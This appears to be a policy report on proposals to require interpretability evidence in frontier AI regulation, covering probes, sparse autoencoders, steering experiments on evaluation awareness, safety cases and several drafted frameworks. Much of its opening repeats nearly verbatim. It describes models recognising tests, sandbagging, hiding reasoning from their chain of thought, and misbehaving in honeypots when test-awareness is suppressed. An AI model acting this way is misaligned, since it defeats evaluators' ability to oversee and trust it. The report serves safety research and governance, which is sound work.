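# Proposals to Require Interpretability Evidence in Frontier AI Regulation

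## What would it mean to require interpretability evidence?

Interpretability is research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Some laboratory leaders, researchers and policy groups want regulation of frontier models to draw on this research. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the amount of computing used to train them. The mildest proposals would require developers to publish how they use interpretability. Under stronger ones, the case for releasing a model would include interpretability evidence, meaning findings from the model's internals that support a claim about its safety.

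A programmer can find the lines of code that explain why an ordinary program did something, but a large neural network has no such lines. Its developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

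Developers can read every number inside a model, but the numbers don't correspond neatly to human concepts. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activation. Early researchers looked at single entries in those lists, the "neurons", and found that most respond to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many of them, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. Even a correct list of concepts might look unfamiliar, because models can solve problems in ways no person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy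 that researchers recognised only afterwards.

### Reading and suppressing "this is a test"

The main tools are easiest to understand when applied to a single concept. A good one for regulators is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its current conversation is a test.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes of this kind for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. An example pair asks whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and one copy ends with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". Averaging the activations on each side and subtracting gives a direction:

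*v* = (mean activation, test side) − (mean activation, deployment side), rescaled to a standard length

To classify a new prompt, they took the dot product of *v* and the activation at every token, averaged the results and compared the average with a threshold. The probe they chose for their later experiments scored 0.816 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Sorting the same prompts by length alone scored 0.584.

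So some pattern in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it is less clear that the pattern represents "this is a test". Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classed as tests often had more structure and formatting, and that it could also score real users' mathematics questions as test-like. Probes for truthfulness have had the same problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts earlier work in which they failed on something as basic as a negated sentence. A probe establishes a correlation, and the model may not use the pattern the probe found.

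A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network. The first layer turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the second rebuilds the original activation from that list. The network is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping few entries nonzero. Each entry corresponds to a feature, a pattern of internal activity that appears to stand for a concept, and people or other AI models then label the feature from the texts that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

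Feature labels are approximate, which matters when a legal claim relies on them. The *System Card* (2025) that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a search for features related to recognising tests. No feature it lists has a label as direct as "this is a test". The researchers chose related features, such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Fictional content and entities", which had become more active on misalignment tests during training.

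Individual features don't show the steps that connect them. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation. In Amodei's example, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates a "Texas" feature. "Texas" and "capital" then together activate "Austin". A circuit for test recognition would run from the cues in a prompt, through features like "Fake or suspicious content", to the model's refusal. Finding circuits is central to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to identify the specific computations behind a behaviour. The work is laborious, and when Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand.

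Steering is the tool for testing what causes a model's behaviour. It changes that behaviour by strengthening or suppressing an internal feature or direction while the model runs. The direction can be the same one that a probe reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, derives both its probe and its steering vector from the same sixteen pairs of prompts.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic built one such direction from two sentences, one describing the assistant as an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation and the other as an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, then suppressed the resulting direction at every token while the model worked through 100 honeypots, which are staged scenarios that offer a chance to misbehave. They repeated this with other directions and features related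 to testing or fiction. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of the scenarios and wrote that the situation looked like a test over 80% of the time. Suppression made those remarks rarer, and for some directions the model misbehaved, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was probably not just a result of disrupting the model.

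That is a real causal result, and about the strongest in the running example, but it has limits. The researchers tuned the steering strength by trial and error, and they acknowledge that the intervention may have impaired the model's reasoning. On a second set of scenarios, about financial crime, suppression produced no misbehaviour. It is also unclear what such a result means. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on a later Anthropic model, quotes the company's two interpretations of a similar finding. The first is that the model would behave worse in real use than in tests. The second is that checking whether it is being tested is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would keep checking in real use and we would learn little from suppressing the check. The method has also generalised poorly so far. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*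 (2026), directions built from contrasting prompts scored around chance across four benchmarks, and the best of the trained probes reached a median of only 0.661.

### Looking from outside and from inside

All of these tools need white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and internal activations as well as its outputs. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places degrees of "grey-box" access between the two and adds a category called "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests. It also puts source code and the training procedure in this category, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts them as white-box, so a statute that used either "white-box" or "outside-the-box" would have to define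 the term.

Black-box testing works on models of any design, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum an audit requires because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. But testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they choose the ones they think relevant. Casper and colleagues note that this misses failures such as backdoors, which only unusual inputs trigger. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

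The word "explanation" also causes confusion in law. When a bank turns down a mortgage application, the applicant may have a right to know why, and Amodei observes that models nobody can explain are legally unusable for such decisions. European Union law also gives some people harmed by automated decisions a right to an explanation. These rules concern individual decisions and the people they affect. Interpretability researchers have long used methods suited to that purpose, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Regulation of frontier models is concerned with whether a model as a whole has dangerous tendencies, including ones that no user has encountered yet. Even a good explanation of one refused mortgage would not show whether the same model sabotages safety research when it has the opportunity. From here on, this report discusses examining the whole model.

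Thorough testing would be enough for most software, but a black-box test of a model supports predictions about real use only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness puts that assumption in doubt. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. It can also sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose, when the test measures a dangerous capability. Amodei compares relying on behaviour here to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which yields some information but isn't reliable. Nguyen and colleagues explain that asking a model whether it suspects a test has a further problem, because the question itself suggests that the model is being tested.

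None of this shows that behavioural evidence is useless or that internal evidence is better. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to sandbag on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, and steering with the best sparse-autoencoder feature recovered about 25%. Adding a line to the prompt that suggested real deployment recovered 83%. A feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 21%, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge safety from feature labels. The model was sandbagging on instruction, though, and prompting might not work as well on a model that sandbagged without being told to. I expect the case for internal evidence to depend mostly on models of that sort.

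## What would it mean to require interpretability evidence?

Interpretability is research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Some laboratory leaders, researchers and policy groups want regulation of frontier models to draw on this research. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the amount of computing used to train them. The mildest proposals would require developers to publish how they use interpretability. Stronger ones would require the case for releasing a model to include interpretability evidence, meaning findings from the model's internals that support a claim about its safety.

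A programmer can find the lines of code that explain why an ordinary program did something, but a large neural network has no such lines. Its developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

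Developers can see all of these numbers, but the numbers don't correspond neatly to human concepts. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own long list of numbers, called its activation. Early researchers looked at single entries in those lists, called neurons, and found that each neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. Even a correct list of concepts might look unfamiliar, because models can solve problems in ways no person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using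 a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers recognised only afterwards.

### Reading and suppressing "this is a test"

The main tools are easiest to understand when applied to a single concept. A good one for regulators is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its current conversation is a test.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes of this kind for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. An example pair asks whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and one copy ends with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". Averaging the activations on each side and subtracting gives a direction:

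*v* = (mean activation, test side) − (mean activation, deployment side), rescaled to a standard length

To classify a new prompt, they took the dot product of *v* with the activation at every token, averaged the results and compared the average with a threshold. The probe they chose for their later experiments scored 0.816 on a measure where 0.5 is what guessing would score and 1 is perfect separation. Sorting the same prompts by length alone scored 0.584.

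So something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it is less clear that it represents "this is a test". Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classed as tests often had more structure and formatting, and that mathematics questions from real users could also score as test-like. Probes for truthfulness have had a similar problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which they failed even on negation. A probe establishes a correlation, and the model may not use the pattern the probe found.

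A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody chose in advance. It is a small two-layer network. The first layer turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the second rebuilds the activation from that list. The network is trained to rebuild accurately while keeping few entries active. Each entry is a feature, a pattern of internal activity that appears to stand for a concept, and people or other AI models label it by looking at the texts that activate it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

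Feature labels are approximate, which matters when a legal claim rests on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes a search for features related to test recognition. None of the features it lists has a label as direct as "this is a test". The researchers worked with features that had related labels, such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Fictional content and entities", and that had grown more active on misalignment tests during training.

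A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a computation, so it shows the steps between features that the features alone leave out. In Amodei's example, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". A circuit for test recognition would run from the cues in a prompt, through features like "Fake or suspicious content", to a refusal. Finding circuits is central to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to identify the computations behind a behaviour. The work is laborious, and when Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand.

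Steering is the tool for testing what causes a model's behaviour. It changes that behaviour by strengthening or suppressing an internal feature or direction while the model runs. The direction can be the same one that a probe reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, derives both its probe and its steering vector from the same sixteen pairs of prompts.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic built one such direction from two sentences, one describing the assistant as an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation and the other describing it as an AI having a conversation with a user. The researchers subtracted the activations for one sentence from those for the other, then suppressed the resulting direction at every token while the model worked through 100 honeypots, which are staged scenarios that offer a chance to misbehave. They repeated this with other directions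 and features related to testing or fiction. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of the scenarios and wrote that the situation looked like a test over 80% of the time. With suppression, it wrote this less often, and for some directions it misbehaved, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Perturbing the model along ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was probably not just a result of perturbing the model strongly.

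That is a real causal result, but the researchers tuned the steering strength by trial and error, and they allow that the intervention may have impaired the model's reasoning. On another set of scenarios, about financial crime, suppression produced no misbehaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on a later Anthropic model, quotes the company's two readings of a similar finding. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask in real use and we would learn little from the experiment. The method has also transferred poorly so far. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), directions built from contrasting prompts scored around chance across four benchmarks, and the best probe reached a median of only 0.661.

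### Looking from outside and from inside

All of these tools need white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and internal activations as well as its outputs. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes degrees of "grey-box" access between the two and adds "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count them as outside-the-box, so a statute that used either term would have to define it.

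Black-box testing works on any model, whatever its design, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum that an audit requires because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they choose the ones they think relevant. Casper and colleagues note that this misses failures such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

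In law, the word "explanation" causes a separate confusion, between explaining one decision and examining a whole model. An applicant who is refused a mortgage may have a right to know why, and Amodei observes that this makes opaque models legally unusable for such decisions. European Union law may likewise entitle people to an explanation when an automated decision has harmed them. Such rules concern one decision and one affected person, and interpretability research has long had methods for explaining single decisions, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Regulation of frontier models is concerned with whether a model as a whole has dangerous tendencies, including ones that no user has met yet. Even a good explanation of one refused mortgage would not reveal whether the same model sabotages safety research when it gets the chance. The discussion from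 here on is about examining the whole model.

A black-box test supports a prediction about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and evaluation awareness puts that assumption in doubt. A model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, whatever goal it conceals. It can also underperform on purpose when the test measures a dangerous capability, which researchers call sandbagging. Amodei compares relying on behaviour here to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which yields some information but is unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues explain that asking a model whether it suspects a test has a further problem, because the question itself suggests to the model that it is being tested.

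None of this shows that internal methods do better. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to sandbag on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to restore it. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, and steering with the best sparse-autoencoder feature recovered about 25%. Adding a line to the prompt that suggested real deployment recovered 83%. A feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, nearly as much as the best feature, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge safety from feature labels. However, the model was sandbagging on instruction, and a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be harder to correct with a prompt. The case for internal evidence rests mostly on models of this second kind.

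A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, complicates the picture. It is output, so anyone with the full transcript can read it without touching an activation. But nothing guarantees that the text reflects the underlying computation. In one of Anthropic's honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. With the testing direction suppressed it deleted them, which suggests that a recognition it had not written down played some part in the refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a newer tool that turns activations into sentences. It turned up cases in which the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the readout suggested that it had decided beforehand. (The readout is also text that a model generates, so it needs checking in its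 turn.)

Policy debate often groups chain of thought with internal evidence because both may show how a model arrived at an answer, and evaluators use both to look for concealed intentions. But the legal requirements would differ. A rule about chain of thought would cover how developers train models to reason in writing and who sees the full text, while a rule about internals would have to cover the model's weights and activations.

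### Where the evidence would go

Developers already publish documents that could include such evidence. A system card is released with a model and reports the model's tests and risks. A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls it a seminal technique in engineering safety-critical systems, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) adapt it to AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Their version consists of the scope within which the case holds, the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Their example of an objective is keeping the yearly probability that the system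 causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Readers are meant to presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

In a system card, a finding from a model's internals can be one interesting result among many, but in a safety case it has to support part of the conclusion. A developer of a fairly weak model can argue that the model is incapable of catastrophic harm, and capability tests may be enough to show that. Buhl and colleagues expect developers of much more capable systems to argue instead that safeguards work, or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe. Anyone making that last argument for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could cite the honeypot experiment, but would have to explain why misbehaviour in up to 8–9% of staged scenarios, under artificial suppression, is compatible with safety in real ones.

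Amodei's own 2025 proposal asks only for disclosure and treats a mandate to run such tests as premature. Four kinds of obligation recur in the wider debate:

- **Disclose practices:** the developer must say how it uses interpretability, with no result to reach.
- **Give evaluators access:** outside examiners must be able to study the model's internals as well as its outputs.
- **Submit internal evidence with a release:** findings from the model's internals must accompany the documents that justify releasing it.
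- **Meet a set standard:** the model must reach a stated result on an examination of its internals.

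## Who has proposed it, and what exactly did they ask for?

Between 2023 and 2025, an alignment researcher, Anthropic and Anthropic's chief executive each suggested how AI rules might use interpretability. None of them wanted governments to require tests of a model's internals immediately. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and a policy group drafted much stricter rules for frontier developers, but none of those drafts mentions interpretability.

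### Two proposals from 2023

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, released in March 2023, included a test by the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, of whether the model could replicate itself autonomously. That month, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger welcomed such tests as a way to measure what models can do, but doubted that they would be enough to assess whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. A model trained directly on a dangerous task will find it hard to hide its ability, because the training keeps pushing its performance up. Looking aligned is much easier, since a deceptive model only has to behave well. In July, Hubinger again concluded in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) that judging alignment would probably take more than behavioural tests.

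Hubinger also worried that regulators might lock in behavioural testing. An auditor who checks a finished model for deception faces a capable adversary trying to avoid detection. A developer who prevents deception from arising may never face that adversary, so checking could be the harder job. If regulators adopted behavioural testing anyway, and passing the tests came to mean "safe", he thought it could become essentially impossible to get laboratories to put real effort into making their models non-deceptive.

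He proposed evaluating the developer's understanding instead. A developer would have to show that it knows what sort of model its training produced, and why. Behavioural tests would continue, and the required level of understanding would rise as they showed models becoming more capable. This standard could be very demanding, but Hubinger was explicit that he was "not asking for a mechanistic-interpretability-based standard". A developer could meet the standard with mechanistic work or with a good enough argument for why its training process yields a safe model. He wanted the rule to be neutral about methods because the best methods may change, and because more people would accept a neutral rule.

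The trouble is that nobody knew how to prove that they understood a model, which Hubinger called a major blocker. He went through some existing techniques and found a way to cheat, or a gap, in each:

- **Causal scrubbing** tests an explanation of a behaviour by scrambling the parts of the model that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then checking whether the behaviour survives. A developer could pass by declaring the entire model relevant to everything, which leaves nothing to scramble.
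- **Auditing games** ask investigators to tell models apart or find differences between them. They measure how good the investigators' tools are, and a good tool doesn't prove that anyone understands the particular model up for release.
- **Prediction** asks the developer to forecast how the model will behave in new situations. A developer could do this by training a similar model and watching what it does, without understanding either of them. The case that matters most, a model that turns on its developers when it has a real chance, is also one that nobody can stage in advance.

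A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was already working on the first loophole. Its researchers were penalising explanations for their size, which counts against an explanation that calls everything relevant. They were also requiring that an adversary could not change the result much by adding back parts of the model that the explanation had dismissed. Neither change addresses Hubinger's other complaint, that causal scrubbing accepts only one form of explanation.

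In follow-up comments, Hubinger suggested a weaker requirement, under which developers would have to explain failures after they happened. Explaining every past failure exactly would be a high bar, perhaps high enough to prevent catastrophic ones. The idea depends on AI progressing slowly enough that the early failures are recoverable. He also suggested requiring developers to fix a bad behaviour only by removing training data, since this would show that they knew what the model had learned from each example, but he conceded that actually retraining a frontier model this way would be too expensive. The post names no law, regulator or penalty, and Hubinger himself describes it as posing an open research problem more than offering a rule ready for adoption.

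Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* followed in June 2023. It responded to a request from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, for views on how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic asked governments to support interpretability research with grants and incentives for universities, nonprofits and companies. It argued that researchers outside the frontier laboratories could then make progress on smaller models.

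Anthropic called regulations mandating interpretable models "premature", mostly for practical reasons. Developers could not comply, and nobody knew when they would be able to. Nobody knew how to measure interpretability either, so a regulator could not tell who had complied. Anthropic also warned governments about "explanations" that give no real and measurable insight into a model.

In the same comment, Anthropic endorsed other mandates that would require developers to disclose their evaluation methods and results, register large training runs with their home government, and undergo external red teaming (adversarial testing by outsiders) before releasing an advanced model. So its objection was specifically to requiring interpretability in 2023. It added that governments might reasonably impose "certain performance and explainability requirements" in future on models above some capability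 threshold, and that this could lead laboratories to invest more in interpretability research.

Anthropic judged it infeasible to require that models be *interpretable* (in places, "fully" interpretable). Its comment doesn't rule out requiring developers to submit whatever interpretability evidence they have, which is far easier to satisfy. Developers can already do this, as Anthropic's own system cards show, though compliance might not be worth much.

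### Amodei's essay of April 2025

Two years later, Amodei was more hopeful about the science but more worried about the time left. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, meaning a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, the checkup could arrive years after the systems that most needed it, a gap his proposals were meant to close.

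He first addressed researchers and companies. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, considerably sooner than his own bet. The goal bound nobody outside Anthropic, and it would be hard to check, because you can't say that a method detects most problems without some idea of how many it has missed. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, and told competitors that if they didn't, Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage over them.

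He proposed that governments require companies to publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not say how large a company would have to be for the rule to apply, or what would happen to one that refused. He noted that Anthropic had already suggested transparency about safety practices as a direction for California law, and thought the federal government or other countries could adopt the idea too.

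Under this rule, a developer that did no interpretability work could comply by saying so. Amodei, the rule's main proponent, expected that companies would learn from one another and outsiders would see who was behaving more responsibly, which would set off what he calls a "race to the top". That only works if people who matter to the company, such as its customers or the engineers it wants to hire, care about what it discloses. The rule would also have suited Anthropic, which had made interpretability central to its research from the start and would have had plenty to disclose. That is no objection to the rule, but it is relevant when weighing Amodei's prediction about which companies would look responsible.

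Amodei rejected a legal duty to run the scans, "at least at this stage". He wrote that the practice was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". Anthropic had made a similar complaint in 2023, that nobody could measure interpretability, and Hubinger had run into the same obstacle. Amodei did think it likely that running and formalising the scans would be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models, for example those at AI Safety Level 4, a high tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He was comfortable with interpretability as a check on release, provided the company could write and revise the check itself.

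His third proposal, export controls on chips, has nothing to do with interpretability on its face. He had long supported controls on sales to China because he wants democracies to stay ahead in AI. The essay gives an additional reason, which runs as follows:

1. Effective, well-enforced controls give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years.
2. They can "spend" part of that lead by waiting before they build truly powerful AI.
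3. Interpretability, which he thought had advanced dramatically in the previous year, uses the time to mature.
4. The "MRI" then essentially works by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

He expected that without controls, China and the United States would reach powerful AI at the same time, and that geopolitical pressure would then make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

The second step is the weak one because nothing in the proposal would make American companies wait, even if a lead over China made waiting safer. They also compete with one another, and chip controls don't change that. A disclosure rule wouldn't make them wait either, because a company can truthfully report that it tested very little and shipped on schedule.

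### Stricter rules, without interpretability

In July 2025 Anthropic turned the transparency idea into draft rules, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which covers much of what Amodei had described. Large developers would publish a plan for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks and release a system card with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. But the framework omits the clause about interpretability, and the word doesn't appear in it.

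The omission matters when a developer ignores interpretability, because the developer would have nothing to report and readers might never notice. Amodei's wording would have required that developer to address the subject. A developer that relied on interpretability would presumably describe it in the system card anyway, along with its other tests.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the framework, argues for keeping the rules general because evaluation methods go out of date within months, which would make rigid government standards especially counterproductive. This argument counts against writing any particular method into law. It applies reasonably well to interpretability, but Anthropic did not make that connection, and requiring a company to disclose how it uses a method is much less rigid than setting a standard.

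By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he defended it as the right policy while nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take. Because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with serious cyberattack capabilities, he believed that period was over. He now wanted frontier models to be regulated somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block or reverse a release.

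The essay doesn't mention interpretability, although this would have been a natural moment to bring it back. Anthropic had said in 2023 that explainability requirements might become reasonable for sufficiently capable models, and Amodei's objection in 2025 applied to "this stage". The nearest thing to an explanation for the omission is a footnote about fixed lists of safety requirements, drawn from Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei writes that items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy when that happens, but legislatures find it much harder to revise a law. An interpretability test written into statute could go wrong the same way, but his point is about requirements in general and would count equally against some of the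 tests he does propose.

The detailed version is Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their reasoning. Behavioural tests are least convincing for loss of control, since a model with concealed goals has a strong incentive to pass them. The review must cover the "analytical rigor" of the risk report, so an evaluator could criticise a developer for relying on behavioural evidence alone for that risk, but the framework would not require the developer to include evidence about the model's internals.

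The framework's reporting duty has a related gap. Developers would have 15 days to report certain incidents, including cases where a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident or learns facts that should make it suspect one. A developer with poor tools for detecting deception would therefore tend to have less to report, which gives developers some incentive not to look. Requiring them to use the best available detection methods, including ones that examine a model's internals, would fix this, but Anthropic did not propose such a requirement.

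OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate the most capable models before public release. If CAISI did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI lists misalignment among the risks that companies should evaluate, and it describes the human ability to "understand, guide, and shape" advanced AI as a fundamental question of governance. But the proposal does not mention interpretability, and its priority for new measurement science is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

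Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, published its plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026 and noted that Google had also released a blueprint for federal legislation. Under ARI's plan, the government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Each framework would have to state how the developer evaluates every covered risk and why those techniques are sufficient. It would also have to set thresholds for taking action, "expressed in terms of model behavior or evaluation results". A regulator could read "evaluation results" as including readings from a probe or as covering only tests of behaviour.

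ARI's plan also contains the most plausible route by which interpretability could become mandatory without anyone legislating for it. The regulator would revise its standards periodically, drawing on safety research and on what developers had already managed to do. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safety measure, the regulator could raise the minimum for all of them, and the margin of safety could not fall below the level of the previous cycle. So if Anthropic, say, showed that examining a model's internals reliably caught concealed goals, every covered developer might have to do likewise a cycle later. (A developer that saw this coming might think twice before demonstrating anything.)

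The table compares the four plans. FLOP are the arithmetic operations used in training, the usual measure of its scale.

| Plan | Who would be bound | What they would have to produce | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | The largest developers; suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual R&D or capital spending | A public safety framework and system cards | Nobody; the attorney general could seek civil penalties |
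| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers of models needing over 10²⁵ FLOP, with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI R&D | The same, plus test results on four risks, a risk report every six months and an independent review | A government agency, possibly only by going to court |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, annual audits and a government evaluation before release | Nobody; CAISI could only recommend changes |
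| ARI, August 2026 | Developers training with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | A safety framework that meets federal standards, published test results and quarterly filings on automated AI research | The government, through a 72-hour emergency order that a court could extend |

All four would be binding if enacted, and none mentions interpretability. This omission doesn't show opposition, since nothing in them prevents a developer from submitting internal evidence or an evaluator from asking for it, and none gives a reason for leaving it out. The explicit objections, from June 2023 and April 2025, were both presented as judgements about the methods of the time. The later plans impose no consequence on a developer that never looks inside its models, and don't even require it to disclose that it hasn't.

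### Asking for time again

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that summer OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to advance alignment. In 2025 he had hoped to gain the same amount of time over China through chip controls, but now he also called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits to the pace, with government support where the law makes this difficult.

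The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the areas in which Amodei expects the time gained by pacing to help, along with alignment, testing and operational discipline. He treats interpretability in both essays as something that policy should make room for, but only the first proposes requiring companies to account for how they use it.

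The September essay contains one demand that bears on internal evidence. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check safety practices and help assess the alignment of finished models and their training processes. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies. Evaluators with this access might be able to see interpretability findings that the company would never publish. Whether they could examine a model's internals themselves would depend on the details of the access.

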